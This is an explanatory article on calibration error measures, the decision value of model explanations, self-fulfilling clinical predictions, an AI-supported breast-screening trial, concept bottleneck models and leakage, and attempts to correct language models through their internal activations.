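The doctors can apply this rule without knowing how the model works, but they need its outputs to be right. Suppose only one in ten patients with an output of 0.3 would deteriorate. The doctors would expect treatment to gain 5 × 0.3 − 1 = 0.5 units per patient compared with doing nothing, but the actual result would be 5 × 0.1 − 1 = −0.5 units.

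An error in the predicted risk doesn't change the decision if the predicted and true risks are on the same side of the threshold. If the true risk is 0.5 rather than the predicted 0.3, the doctors were still right to treat. A ward with one threshold can therefore tolerate much miscalibration far from it. A vendor that sells the model to many hospitals can tolerate less, because an error that is harmless at one hospital's threshold may change decisions at another's.

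Good calibration alone doesn't make a model useful. In *Testable and Actionable Calibration for Full Swap Regret*, Bairaktari, Hu and colleagues (2026) imagine a forecaster who gives a 20% chance of rain on half of all days and 80% on the other half, and both forecasts match how often it rains. Someone who carries an umbrella only when the forecast is above 50% makes the right choice on 80% of days. A forecaster who said 50% every day would also be perfectly calibrated, but anyone relying on that forecast would be right only half the time.

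### Measuring calibration error

No real model is perfectly calibrated, so a hospital needs to measure how far off its model is. *Can a calibration metric be both testable and actionable?* (Rossellini, Soloff and colleagues, 2025) calls a measure testable if people can estimate it reliably from a limited number of cases, and actionable if a small value guarantees good decisions. The paper compares three measures, in which f(X) is the model's output for a patient and Y is 1 if she deteriorates and 0 if not.

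Expected calibration error (ECE) is the average gap between the output and the true frequency:

ECE = E | E[Y | f(X)] − f(X) |.

The inner term, E[Y | f(X)], is the frequency of deterioration among patients with exactly the same output. If half of all patients get an output of 0.3 but only 10% of them deteriorate, and the model is calibrated for the rest, the ECE is 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1.

Distance to calibration measures how far one would have to move the outputs to make the model perfectly calibrated. It is the smallest possible value of

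E | g(X) − f(X) |,

where g can be any perfectly calibrated model.

Cutoff calibration error looks at ranges of outputs, such as everything from 20% to 30%. For each range, it multiplies the share of patients in the range by the gap between their average output and the frequency with which they deteriorate. The error is the largest result for any range I:

max over I of | E[(Y − f(X)) · 1{f(X) in I}] |.

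The factor 1{f(X) in I} is 1 for patients in the range and 0 for everyone else.

Rossellini and colleagues give an example, adapted here to the ward, in which the measures give very different results. Suppose 20% of patients will deteriorate, and the model outputs 0.19 for every patient who will and 0.21 for every patient who won't. Changing every output to 0.2 would make the model perfectly calibrated and would move each output by only 0.01. The model's distance to calibration is therefore at most 0.01, which is excellent by that measure. But a ward that treats everyone above 0.2 gets every decision wrong. In 100 patients, it treats 80 needlessly, which loses 80 units, and fails to treat the 20 who need it, which forgoes a gain of another 80 units.

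| Measure | Value in the example | What a small value guarantees | Can a hospital estimate it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected calibration error | 0.33 | No other use of the outputs would give much better decisions | Not in general |
| Distance to calibration | At most 0.01 | Nothing about decisions | Yes |
| Cutoff calibration error | 0.168 | No other rule with a single cutoff would give much better decisions | Yes |

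With the ward's gains and losses, ECE guarantees that the ward loses at most five times the ECE, or 1.65 units per patient. The actual loss is 1.6 units.

ECE is hard to estimate when a model has many inputs, because the model may give every patient a slightly different output, such as 0.1204 for one and 0.1207 for the next. The hospital then has only one patient for each output, who either deteriorates or doesn't, so it has no frequency to compare with the output. Collecting more patients only adds more outputs. *A Ranking Approach for Measuring Calibration* (Chatterjee and Barber, 2026) gives a limit for a version of ECE that squares the gaps. If a model's outputs can take every value around 50%, then every method of estimating this error has some population of patients for which its average estimate is wrong by about 0.125 or more, however large the sample.

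In practice, people group similar outputs into bins and compare each bin's average output with its true frequency. This can hide the problem, because a bin from 15% to 25% would contain every patient in the example, with an average output of 20.6% and a true frequency of 20%. Cutoff calibration error reveals the problem because it covers every range of outputs, including one that contains only the patients at 21%.

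Chatterjee and Barber propose a different substitute, called rankECE. A program sorts the patients by predicted risk, multiplies each patient's error, Y − f(X), by that of the next patient in the order, and averages the products. If the outputs are right, the products average zero. If patients with an output of 0.3 have a true risk of 0.1, their errors average −0.2 and the products average 0.04, the square of the gap. The result can fall well below the squared ECE only if the miscalibration changes erratically from one output to the next. However, the hospital needs 10,000 patients before the paper's general bound puts the estimate within about 0.03 of its expected value with 95% confidence.

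Bairaktari and colleagues think cutoff calibration error gives too weak a guarantee, because it compares the ward's decisions only with those from a restricted set of other rules. Rossellini and colleagues defend the restriction by pointing out that nobody would carry an umbrella only when the chance of rain was between 20% and 50%. Bairaktari and colleagues reply that any such restriction is somewhat arbitrary and weakens the guarantee. They also prove that some compromise is unavoidable, because no measure can both guarantee good decisions to people who take every output exactly at face value and approach zero on large samples from a perfectly calibrated model.

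The paper's compromise is to change what the decision maker does. Roughly, a doctor rounds the output before acting on it, so 0.1204 and 0.1207 both become 12%, and the hospital can count outcomes among its many patients at 12%. The paper's measure, soft-binned calibration decision loss, then covers every kind of decision, and estimates of it become more accurate with sample size at nearly the best possible rate. The gain over cutoff calibration error is small for a ward that uses one threshold, but it matters more to a vendor who can't foresee how customers will use the outputs.

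All these measures compare outputs with outcomes, so they can mislead a hospital once its doctors act on the outputs and change the outcomes.

### Forecasts and effects

Carrying an umbrella has no effect on the rain, so someone deciding whether to take one needs only a forecast and a sense of how much they mind getting wet. Treatment is meant to change a patient's outcome, so the rule of treating above 0.2 depends on both her risk without treatment and how much treatment would help. A model trained on the records of patients who received the usual care may not provide either estimate.

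*When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2023) gives a hypothetical example of how acting on an accurate prediction can harm patients. A hospital gives radiotherapy to all its patients with end-stage cancer and wants to spare some of them the side effects. It builds a model that predicts six-month survival from tumour growth rate, then treats only the patients with the best predicted survival, who have slow-growing tumours. But fast-growing tumours respond better to radiotherapy, so the hospital has stopped treating the patients who benefited.

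Suppose there are 100 patients of each kind. Of those with slow-growing tumours, 60 survive six months with or without radiotherapy. Of those with fast-growing tumours, 40 survive with it and 20 without it. The new policy reduces the number of survivors from 100 to 80, but the model's AUROC rises from 0.60 to 0.71 because the patients it rated as worse off now do much worse. A hospital that monitored only the model's accuracy would think the policy was a success.

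A useful model can also look worse after people start using it. Suppose patients with an output of 30% really have a 30% risk of deteriorating, and treatment halves it. Once doctors treat them, only 15% deteriorate, and the model appears badly miscalibrated. If the vendor retrains it on the new records, it will output 15% for similar patients. That is below the treatment threshold, so doctors will stop treating them and the risk will go back to 30%.

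Van Amsterdam and colleagues prove a general result of this kind. If a model is calibrated both before and after a hospital starts using it to choose treatments, then either the hospital treats the same patients as before or it has changed treatment only where treatment makes no difference. The proof assumes a simple setting, with one yes-or-no feature and a hospital that used to treat everybody or nobody. But the warning applies more widely, since people often monitor a model by checking whether its accuracy and calibration hold up.

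Van Amsterdam and colleagues argue that the best test is a cluster randomised trial, which gives some doctors or wards access to the model at random and compares their patients' health with that of other patients. Researchers can also build models that predict a patient's outcome under each treatment. Doctors need these predictions to choose between treatments, but they are harder to check because nobody sees what would have happened under a treatment the patient didn't get.

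### What was missing in the asthma case

The pneumonia model that rated patients with asthma as low-risk came from a mid-1990s project, which Caruana, Lou and colleagues describe in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare*. The project aimed to predict which patients with pneumonia could safely stay at home. Neural networks were the most accurate models, with an AUROC of 0.86 on one dataset, compared with 0.77 for logistic regression. The researchers found the asthma pattern in a separate system that learned readable rules, rather than by inspecting a neural network. One of those rules was that asthma lowers the risk of death, and the researchers concluded that the neural networks had certainly learned the same thing.

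The researchers knew several ways to repair a network, such as removing asthma from its inputs, but they rejected the networks because they couldn't tell what else needed repair. Pregnant women with pneumonia, for example, might also have received quick and aggressive care, and a network might have learned to recommend sending them home. The researchers used logistic regression instead, in which anyone could see and change the weight for asthma.

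The pattern was correct as a forecast. Caruana (2022), in the slides *Friends Dont Let Friends Deploy Black Box Models*, says a model like this is good for health insurers but needs repair before doctors use it to choose treatment. An insurer wants to know how many patients will die under the usual care, and its forecast doesn't alter that care. A doctor deciding whether to send a patient home wants to know the patient's risk at home. The records contained little evidence of that risk for patients with asthma, because they had usually gone straight to intensive care.

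So the project lacked causal knowledge about patients rather than an explanation of the model. "The model gives patients with asthma a lower risk" is a true and complete account of what the model does with asthma, but doctors had to supply the part about intensive care themselves. *Explainable AI in healthcare* (Carriero, de Hond and colleagues, 2025) makes the same point about explanation methods in general, arguing that they can describe how a model works but are a poor guide to causes in the body, and so a poor basis for advising patients.

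Caruana and colleagues' later work shows that a readable model can expose a suspect effect without explaining it or showing how to correct it. They trained one on the records of 14,199 patients with pneumonia. It adds up 56 terms, made up of separate effects and a few interactions, and draws a graph of each. Asthma again lowered the predicted risk, and so did chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain. Caruana and colleagues suspected that these patients also got earlier or more aggressive care, but the graphs could not confirm this, so they wanted further investigation before changing the model. The graphs also could not supply the correct values. Setting the effect of asthma to zero stops it from falsely lowering the predicted risk, but doesn't reveal how many patients with asthma would die at home.

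The readable model did expose the error, though, and it was no less accurate. Its AUROC was 0.858, compared with 0.846 for a random forest, which averages many decision trees. Queries could have revealed the asthma effect too, but the researchers were worried about patterns nobody had thought of, and a doctor can look through 56 graphs for anything odd. The explanation showed the asthma effect, but interpreting it required somebody who knew how hospitals treat asthma.

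### What an explanation is worth

Decision theory offers a way to measure the value of such help. In *Interpretability research already has a framework for actionability. It's called decision theory*, Hullman argues that researchers should first define a decision exactly, then judge explanations by how much they improve it. The definition includes the possible actions, the possible states of the world, what the decision maker gets to see, and the score for each combination of action and state. The value of a piece of information is how much it raises the average score of the best possible decisions.

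In the earlier example, 20 of 100 patients would deteriorate. Without a model, the ward can do no better than zero, because treating everyone gives 4 × 20 − 80 = 0 units and treating nobody also gives zero. If a model picks out 30 patients, of whom 15 would deteriorate, treating those 30 gives 4 × 15 − 15 = 45 units, which is 45 more than the ward could achieve without the predictions.

Now the vendor adds a feature attribution to each alert. If the doctors still treat the same 30 patients, the attributions are worth nothing, however faithful they are. If the attributions lead the doctors to notice that five of the alerts came from a faulty breathing sensor, and to leave out those five patients, who were never in danger, they are worth 5. If they also lead the doctors to leave out two patients who needed treatment, the ward loses 8 and would have been better off without the attributions.

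*Explanations are a Means to an End* (Guo, Ustun and Hullman, 2025) considers an ideal decision maker who sees all of a model's inputs and knows exactly how they relate to the outcome. Neither the model's prediction nor an explanation calculated from the inputs and the prediction can help her, because neither contains information she doesn't already have. Explanations can help real people only because people can't extract all the information in the inputs.

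This result doesn't make the readable pneumonia model worthless, because an ideal decision maker would already know how dangerous pneumonia is for a patient with asthma at home, which the records failed to show. The theorem is more useful for planning trials. Before testing an explanation, researchers can work out how much anyone could improve on the task. If there is almost no room for improvement, no explanation will show a benefit there.

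Guo and colleagues used this approach to reanalyse two earlier experiments. In one, people judged whether hotel reviews were fake. Highlighting words with LIME raised their accuracy by 10 percentage points over no explanation, while highlighting words at random raised it by 7. The confidence intervals overlap heavily, so much of the benefit may have been unrelated to what the model computed. In the other, Bansal and colleagues' sentiment task, explanations changed accuracy by at most two points in either direction, and most contained almost no useful information that people's own judgements didn't already reflect.

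Guo and colleagues disagree with Fok and Weld's view that an explanation must let people verify the answer. Telling a doctor that a model is often wrong doesn't let her verify any particular prediction, but it may lead her to rely on her own examination and so make a better decision. This supports the case for doing without explanations, since such a warning can be based on the model's track record alone.

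Hullman also thinks many experiments with users are almost impossible to interpret, because the researchers tell participants to aim for one thing and then score them on another. A doctor who has been told only to be accurate should leave a patient with a 30% risk untreated, because that patient will probably be fine. If she weighs the ward's gains and losses instead, she should treat the patient. Researchers who told her to be accurate but scored her on those gains and losses would wrongly count her decision not to treat as a mistake.

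### Several answers, or none

A model can also help by indicating how uncertain its prediction is. Conformal prediction can attach a margin of error to a predicted number, or produce a set of possible diagnoses that contains the right one 90% of the time. Whether the set is useful depends on the action the doctor is considering. If it contains two bacterial infections that respond to the same antibiotic, she can prescribe it without knowing which is present. She still has to find out which it is if one infection is bacterial and the other viral.

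Trials of such sets have had mixed results. In a randomised trial reported in *Conformal Prediction Sets Improve Human Decision Making* (Cresswell, Sui and colleagues, 2024), people were more accurate with conformal sets than with fixed-size sets that had the same coverage. Conformal sets grow when the model is unsure, so their size indicates how hard the case is. *Evaluating the Utility of Conformal Prediction Sets for AI-Advised Image Labeling* (Zhang, Chatzimparmpas and colleagues, 2024) compared conformal sets with a simple display of the model's top answer or top few answers. For easy images, the sets were no better than the simpler displays and sometimes worse. They had some advantage for images unlike the model's training images, especially when the sets were small.

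A model can also abstain and leave the case to a person. When it should do so depends on how much of the person's time this takes and how good their help is. Suppose a doctor's examination takes time worth 0.4 units and always shows whether the patient would deteriorate. The ward then treats only the patients who need it, and the average result for a patient with risk p is 4p − 0.4. This is better than doing nothing when p is above 0.1, and better than treating at once, which gives 5p − 1, when p is below 0.6. The ward should therefore call a doctor for patients between 10% and 60%, treat those above 60% immediately and leave the rest untreated.

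This would justify the ward's alert threshold. For the woman with a 12% risk, an examination gains 0.08 units on average, while treating her at once would lose 0.4. The range would shrink if examinations were less reliable or doctors were busier. A model's uncertainty is therefore not enough reason for it to abstain, since handing a case to a doctor who also gets it wrong achieves nothing.

Tests of abstention often report only that a model makes fewer errors on the cases it keeps. But patients depend on the final decision in every case, and people may behave differently when a machine hands them the difficult ones. In *Role of Human-AI Interaction in Selective Prediction*, Bondi, Koster and colleagues (2022) tested this with wildlife images. People judged the images passed to them significantly better when they knew the system had deferred but didn't see its answer. This suggests that showing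 people a doubtful prediction can make their judgments worse, even when it comes with a warning.

### A trial of AI in breast screening

MASAI, the largest completed randomised trial of AI in breast screening, used a score to decide how much human attention each case should get. European screening programmes normally have two radiologists read every mammogram, and many countries are short of radiologists. The trial, in southwest Sweden, randomly assigned 105,934 women either to this double reading or to reading with the help of an AI system called Transpara.

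In the trial that Lång, Josefsson and colleagues report in *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading*, the system gave each examination a score from 1 to 10, with about a tenth of examinations at each level. One radiologist read each examination scored 1 to 9, and two read each examination scored 10. The radiologists saw the scores and had instructions to call back women in the top 1% for further tests unless the finding was obviously a false alarm. The trial tested this rule for using the score, which did not need to be calibrated in the usual sense because it was not a probability of cancer.

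*Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) reported how many cancers the screening found. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, January 2026) gave the final results, which covered interval cancers. These are cancers that screening missed and doctors diagnosed before the next round or within two years.

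| Result | With AI | Standard double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening | 338 (6.4 per 1,000 women) | 262 (5.0 per 1,000) |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Share of cancers that screening caught | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Share of women without cancer correctly cleared | 98.5% | 98.5% |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |

The trial mainly tested whether AI support would lead to many more interval cancers. The rate with AI support was 0.88 times the rate without it, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.65 to 1.18. The researchers had decided in advance to accept an increase of up to 20%, so the result met their standard, and the AI group needed 44% fewer readings. The result doesn't show that AI support reduces interval cancers, because the confidence interval includes both a fall and a rise.

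The 76 extra cancers found by screening with AI are harder to interpret, because the rates imply only about 11 fewer interval cancers. Some of the others would probably have been found in a later screening round, and some might never have caused harm. Hernström and colleagues offer some reassurance, since most of the extra cancers were small invasive ones and the least aggressive kind of early cancer did not increase. But the trial did not measure deaths from breast cancer, so its evidence about the benefit to patients is incomplete.

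It also tested one version of one system, with one maker's mammography machines and 16 radiologists at a single reading centre. Other prospective studies have found smaller gains. According to *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*, a Korean study found 13.8% more cancers with AI support, and a Swedish study that replaced one of two radiologists with AI found about as many as before. In November 2026, England began a much larger trial that will involve nearly 700,000 women over three years (CNA, *England launches world's largest AI-aided breast cancer screening trial*, 2026).

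Another Swedish trial, ScreenTrustMRI, used an AI score to choose women for an additional scan. It invited women whose mammograms looked normal but whose scores were in the top 6.9% (Strand, 2026, *Forskningsrapport*). *Can AI Risk Prediction Optimize the Use of Supplemental MRI* (Hall, 2026) reports that the rate of "early detection failure" was more than five times lower among the women who had an MRI scan. This comparison measures the scan's effect on women with high scores, which the risk score itself doesn't measure. It doesn't show that the AI score selects women better than another method would.

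In MASAI, for examinations with scores of 8 to 10, Transpara could also mark suspicious places on the image and give each a score from 1 to 98. The radiologists first read the image without the marks and then turned them on. In one example, a mark with a score of 84 circled a small mass that turned out to be a 5-millimetre cancer.

The marks are an explanation only in a weak sense. They show which parts of the image the system rated as suspicious, but not why it did so or how it combined the parts into a score for the whole examination. They are more like additional predictions, each about one spot in the breast, which a radiologist can examine and a biopsy can test. Fok and Weld's theory suggests that this kind of output is the most likely to help. The trial can't show whether it did, because radiologists in the AI group used the scores, the marks and the new reading rules together. About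 70% of examinations scored 7 or lower and had no marks. A single radiologist read each of these using the image and an unexplained score, and these examinations account for most of the readings that the trial saved.

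## Models built to be audited and corrected

A doctor who disagrees with a black-box model's prediction can, before anyone acts on it, correct an input, such as a mistyped breathing rate, and run the model again, or she can overrule the output. If the inputs are right but the model misreads them, for instance by taking a smudge on an X-ray for a bone spur, she can only overrule the output and work out the right answer alone. Some researchers therefore design models with readable intermediate steps, so that a person can correct one mistake and leave the rest to the model.

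### Predictions made from named concepts

The best-known design is the concept bottleneck model, an older idea that *Concept Bottleneck Models* (Koh, Nguyen et al., 2020) adapted to modern neural networks. The first part of the model, g, turns an input x into scores for a list of concepts that people chose in advance. The second part, f, computes the prediction from those scores alone, so the output is f(g(x)). Developers build one by resizing one layer of an ordinary network to have one unit per concept, then training each unit to match people's labels for that concept.

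One of these models grades knee arthritis from X-rays. Its first part scores ten features, such as bone spurs and narrowing of the joint space, and its second part uses those scores to calculate a grade from 0 to 3. If a radiologist sees that a supposed bone spur is only a flaw in the image, she changes that score and the second part recalculates the grade.

Koh and colleagues simulated such corrections by replacing the model's scores with radiologists' labels. Correcting two of the ten features cut the typical error from more than 0.4 of a grade to about 0.3. This slightly overstates the benefit, because radiologists use the same features to decide the grade, so their labels already contained part of the answer. No radiologist worked with the model in the experiment.

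The bottleneck model was no less accurate than an ordinary network on the knee X-rays, but it was less accurate on photographs of 200 bird species, which it described by 112 attributes such as wing colour. An ordinary network misidentified 17.5% of the birds, and a bottleneck model whose two parts were trained separately misidentified 24%. Training the parts together reduced the error to 19.9%, because the network could adjust its concepts to suit the task, but corrections then helped less. In one knee model that gave too little weight to matching the concept labels, supplying the true concept values slightly increased the error.

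A bottleneck can also make a model rely less on coincidental patterns in its training data. Koh and colleagues pasted each bird species onto its own kind of background for training, then swapped the backgrounds for testing. The ordinary network got 63% of the birds wrong, and the bottleneck models got 48% to 50% wrong. Several species share each attribute, so a black wing appeared against many backgrounds during training, and the network was less likely to learn to predict the attribute from the background.

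### Information hidden in the concepts

A concept score can carry more information than its name suggests. Suppose the hospital's model has a concept called "laboured breathing", scored from 0 to 1. Among patients whose breathing is laboured, it gives 0.9 to those who look likely to get worse and 0.7 to the others. A nurse would take either score to mean "probably laboured", but the second part of the model has learned to treat 0.9 as dangerous and 0.7 as safe. If a doctor examines a patient who scored 0.7, finds that her breathing is laboured, and correctly raises the score to 1, the model will wrongly flag the patient as in danger.

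Researchers call this leakage. A concept score Ĉ leaks information about the outcome Y if

I(Ĉ; Y) > I(C; Y),

where C is the true value of the concept and I measures how much one quantity reveals about another. *Towards Reasonable Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) measures leakage by surplus accuracy. If the best possible predictor could be right 80% of the time from the true concepts, and a model that supposedly uses only those concepts is right 88% of the time, the other eight points must come from somewhere else. The same paper warns that correcting a leaky model can make it less accurate, because the person supplies only the concept's true value and wipes out whatever else the score contained.

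One remedy is to round each score to yes or no before the second part uses it. In the example, 0.9 and 0.7 would both become "yes", and the hidden difference would disappear. *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) describes these "hard" bottlenecks as a somewhat ad hoc way to limit the information that gets through.

*Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) tests for leakage by shuffling the concept labels among the training images, so that the labels carry no information about their images. A model that predicts only from its concepts should then do no better than chance. Hard bottlenecks scored at or near chance, but a design that gets its concepts without human labels was almost as accurate as before, so its predictions did not depend much on what the concepts meant.

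*Rethinking Concept Bottleneck Models* (Tapli, Bouniot and colleagues, 2026) describes an extreme version of this problem. A popular kind of bottleneck model still classified more than 85% of ordinary photographs correctly when its "concepts" were random strings of letters or terms from Roman law. This is possible because the model can recover the image's features by recombining the concepts. Suppose an image has two features, a and b, and the model computes the concepts c₁ = a + b and c₂ = a − b. If the output is ½c₁ + ½c₂, it equals a, whatever the concepts are called. When both parts of a model only multiply and add in this way, they amount to a single step from image to label.

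Adding a non-linear step to the first part prevents the collapse. With meaningless concepts, accuracy then fell by about 25 percentage points, to roughly 60%. Random guessing among the 100 classes would achieve 1%, so plenty of information was still getting through.

Tapli and colleagues also measured how much accuracy their bottleneck model lost compared with an unrestricted classifier on the same image network. With an older network, the bottleneck model scored 85.5% and the unrestricted classifier scored 91.3%. On a harder task, recognising places, the scores were 35.4% and 47.3%. With the strongest network they tried, the gap on the first task narrowed to half a percentage point, with scores of 96.1% and 96.6%.

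Espinosa Zarlenga (2026) argues in *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* that some leakage is useful because lists of concepts are usually incomplete. A model without a concept for scales, for example, will struggle to recognise reptiles. With only 22 bird attributes, a bottleneck model with little leakage identified 47.6% of the birds. A second model with the same attributes plus 500 unnamed units identified 73.3%, and it predicted the 22 attributes about as accurately.

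The second model also responded well to corrections, because its training penalised mistakes made when it was given the true concepts. Without that penalty, some leaky models hardly improved when people corrected them. Espinosa Zarlenga then compared the five inputs that mattered most for each species. On average, the leaky model and the stricter one shared 4.3 of the five, compared with 4.5 for two strict models that differed only in their random seed.

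This is good evidence that people can correct a leaky model. It is less reassuring for an auditor, because the unnamed units added about 26 points of accuracy and nobody knows what they respond to. One of them could be responding to a hospital's tag on an X-ray. Espinosa Zarlenga agrees that such shortcuts are a legitimate worry but considers them a problem for neural networks in general.

A low leakage score can be misleading too. *Measuring What Matters* (2026) compares four designs, one of which had almost no measured leakage because it predicted the label from the image rather than from its concepts. Correcting every concept in such a model might not improve its prediction.

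### The case for several checkpoints

Yang wants language models to expose readable states at several points while they compute an output, and calls this property "generative interpretability". People must be able to understand what each state means without a separate tool to decode it, and changing a state must change what the model computes afterwards.

Yang gives the example of a system that handles refund requests, with a checkpoint at the amount, where a mistake is expensive. Suppose a customer writes that one of two £40 lamps arrived broken. A neural network reads the message and fills in some fields: two damaged items, refund allowed, amount £80. Nobody can follow how the network filled them in, but the meaning of "amount" is clear, and the payment step pays whatever that field contains. A clerk can change £80 to £40 before any money moves. To see why the amount was wrong, she also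 needs the earlier field, where the network recorded two damaged lamps.

Yang argues that nothing less than several internal checkpoints is enough for language models. Yang rejects post hoc explanations, one of the weaker designs, because the output already exists by the time anyone can read them. But an output that exists may not have taken effect yet. A shop, for example, could hold every refund for a few seconds while a program explains it and a clerk decides whether to approve it.

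A chain of thought fails for a different reason, according to Yang. A language model computes each word or part of a word separately, so a written reasoning step is an output. A reader can reject the step but can't trace it to the computation that went wrong, and the text may not reflect that computation. Both points are fair, but a clerk who only wants to stop the wrong refund can do so by rejecting a bad step.

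Yang argues that a single checkpoint, as in a concept bottleneck, is not enough because it covers only one stage of a long computation. Yang relies on a theoretical result that any efficiently computable function breaks down into a network of small steps. This result does not show that the steps would mean anything to a person, or that an auditor has to see more than one of them. The clerk can prevent the loss by checking the amount alone, and needs further checkpoints only to find the cause, so the number of checkpoints needed depends on the auditor's goal. Yang also relies on an experiment in *Interpretability without actionability* (Basu, Patel and colleagues, 2026), but it is weak evidence that a single checkpoint is not enough.

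Yang also argues against asking for more, such as a fully readable language model. A space with 1,000 dimensions has room for only 1,000 directions that are exactly perpendicular to one another, but for vastly more that are nearly perpendicular. Language models seem to use these nearly perpendicular directions to represent many more concepts than they have dimensions. Requiring every direction to have only one meaning would give up most of that capacity. The argument is plausible for language models, but it doesn't apply to models that use a few dozen hospital measurements, for which Rudin's case for readable models is strongest.

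The argument depends on Yang's premise that people can spot undesired behaviour only in states they understand. The script that found the planted flaws in the stroke models is a counterexample. In the refund system, a program could also compare the amount with the price of the damaged goods. Whoever wrote the program would need to know what the field meant, but nobody would have to read the field each time.

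The second requirement is also weaker than it looks. It guarantees that changing the amount changes what follows, but a model could satisfy it even if its later steps also used information that bypassed the checkpoints.

Yang's paper is a proposal and reports no experiments. Existing systems of this kind combine small neural networks with rules for one narrow task. Yang lists three unsolved problems: building a vocabulary broad enough for a general-purpose model, joining it to a neural network, and deciding which kinds of knowledge belong in rules. As a sign of how hard the first problem is, Yang cites the Cyc project, which began trying to write down general knowledge as rules in the 1980s.

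*Beyond Post-hoc Explanation* (Leonelli, 2026) makes a more specific proposal. A language model would read a benefit claimant's documents and suggest values for facts such as employment, income and residency. A Bayesian network would then use these values to calculate whether the person is eligible. The network, which experts would design in advance, is a diagram of variables with explicit probabilities for how each depends on others. If the suggested values contradicted one another, the system would run the language model on the documents again. A caseworker could check the recorded income against a payslip.

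Leonelli's design is also a plan rather than a tested system, and Leonelli identifies the translation of documents into variables as its least certain part. The language model would do this translation and could misread a document. A misread payslip would be easy to catch. A variable like "is making a genuine effort to find work" would look just as tidy in the diagram but be much harder to check.

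### Whether a checkpoint is an explanation

If an explanation is a human-readable account of why a model gave a prediction, then "two damaged lamps at £40 each, so refund £80" is an explanation, and Yang's models would supply one with every output. *Actionable Interpretability Must Be Defined in Terms of Symmetries* (Barbiero, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues, 2026) makes readable concepts part of the definition of interpretability. Two of its four conditions are that the user can predict the model's output and that the model's concepts mean the same as the user's. A checkpointed model could meet the condition about meaning at its checkpoints but would stay opaque between them.

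Still, this kind of explanation differs from a post hoc one because it is part of the computation. The woman's doctor can edit a field that contains "breathing: laboured", but not an attribution that assigns five percentage points to her breathing rate.

So generative interpretability builds an explanation into the model, which somewhat weakens the modest claim that people can audit, test and act on predictions without a readable account. To correct a mistake in the middle of a computation, a person has to know which part of the model holds the mistaken item. Often she can change the input instead. The clerk, for example, could rewrite the customer's message more clearly and run the system again. But a radiologist can't redraw an X-ray to remove a smudge that the model has misclassified as a bone spur. If she wants the model to recompute its grade using what she knows, the most practical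 way is to correct a readable concept.

Even then, she uses the concept as a claim about the knee. She looks at the image, sees no spur and changes the score, without needing to know why the model predicted one. Fok and Weld expect this kind of checkable output to help people. How the concept affects the grade matters to her only because her correction has to work.

### Correcting ordinary models from the inside

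Most models have no built-in checkpoints, so researchers have looked for meaningful states inside ordinary networks and tried to change them. Basu and colleagues compared several ways of doing this on 400 short medical cases. Doctors had judged that 144 of the cases described a hazard, such as a dangerous drug interaction, and that the other 256 were harmless. A doctor wrote half of the cases for the study, and the other half were real messages from American patients.

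The study used two language models of modest size. Steerling-8B, a concept bottleneck model with 33,732 medical concepts, recognised 51 of the 144 hazards, while Qwen 2.5 7B, an ordinary model, recognised 65.

Basu and colleagues then trained linear probes, simple classifiers that take a model's internal activations as input. Using Qwen's activations, the best probe separated hazards from harmless cases with an AUROC of 0.98. The researchers concluded that the model contained the information it needed but did not act on it, and tried four ways to make it do so.

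On Steerling, they changed the 20 concepts most closely associated with each kind of hazard. On Qwen, they used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that splits activations into thousands of features, and set 20 hazard-related features to the levels typical of the cases Qwen had caught. The other two methods, activation patching and a steering vector, shifted Qwen's activations from the average for missed hazards towards the average for caught ones. The table gives the best result for each method, plus a control that used random concepts. The Steerling figures cover only the cases written for the study.

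| What the researchers changed | Missed hazards corrected | Caught hazards lost |
|---|---|---|
| Steerling: hazard concepts switched off | 17 of 85 | 25 of 47 |
| Steerling: random concepts switched off | 26 of 85 | 29 of 47 |
| Qwen: hazard features | 0 of 79 | 0 of 65 |
| Qwen: activation patching | 16 of 79 | 5 of 65 |
| Qwen: steering vector | 19 of 79 | 4 of 65 |

On Steerling, changing the relevant concepts worked no better than changing random ones, and, oddly, switching the hazard concepts off worked best. Changing the features in Qwen changed none of its answers, although 3,695 features had a statistically significant link with hazards. The steering vector did best, raising the number of hazards Qwen caught from 65 to 80, but only at high strength. At a tenth of that strength, it corrected five cases and made five others wrong.

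Yang cites the failure on Steerling as evidence against single checkpoints. Basu and colleagues instead attribute it to the concept layer contributing very little to the answers. Nearly all of Steerling's concept scores were close to zero, and the information seems to have bypassed the layer. A second checkpoint that the model could also bypass would not have helped. The experiment is better evidence for Yang's other requirement, that a checkpoint must affect the output.

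The gap between what Qwen represents and what it does is probably smaller than the paper's headline figure of 53 percentage points. That figure is the difference between an AUROC of 98% and the 45% of hazards that Qwen caught, which are different measures. A keyword search also decided which answers counted as warnings, and it missed many that were phrased in the third person, such as advice to contact the patient's doctor. Better scoring rules raised the share of hazards caught from 45% to 73%, or about 40 more hazards. Many of the errors that the researchers tried to correct may therefore have been warnings that the search missed because of their wording.

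The probe's success may also be partly due to the style of the text. Of the 144 hazards, 132 were in cases written for the study, while 188 of the 256 harmless cases were real messages. A probe that only told these two sources apart would have an AUROC of about 0.83, though the actual probe did much better than that.

None of this accounts for the poor results of the correction methods, which were tested on the same cases. The researchers even calculated the steering direction from the same 144 hazards they tested it on, which should have inflated its results. Their comparison also leaves out the harmless cases, so it doesn't show whether the strong push produced more false alarms.

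Basu and colleagues suggest a more promising use for the probe. A hospital could leave the model unchanged, run the probe alongside it, and send a case to a person whenever the probe detects a hazard that the answer does not mention. The probe would need access to the model's activations, but nobody would have to read or understand them. This fits the claim that people sometimes need access to a model's internals but not a readable account of them. The hospital would still have to find out whether a separate classifier, trained on the messages themselves, worked just as well.

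### When a finding about a model is useful

Orgad, Barez and colleagues (2026) collect several more successful attempts in *Interpretability Can Be Actionable*. In one, researchers estimated how much each training example had helped or harmed a robot's performance, removed the harmful ones, and matched or beat the best earlier results with a third of the data. In another, researchers extracted new chess concepts from the program AlphaZero and taught them to grandmasters. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* describes another, Sieve, a set of sparse autoencoders that improved a language model's work on programming tasks by adjusting features related to regular expressions, a notation for searching text.

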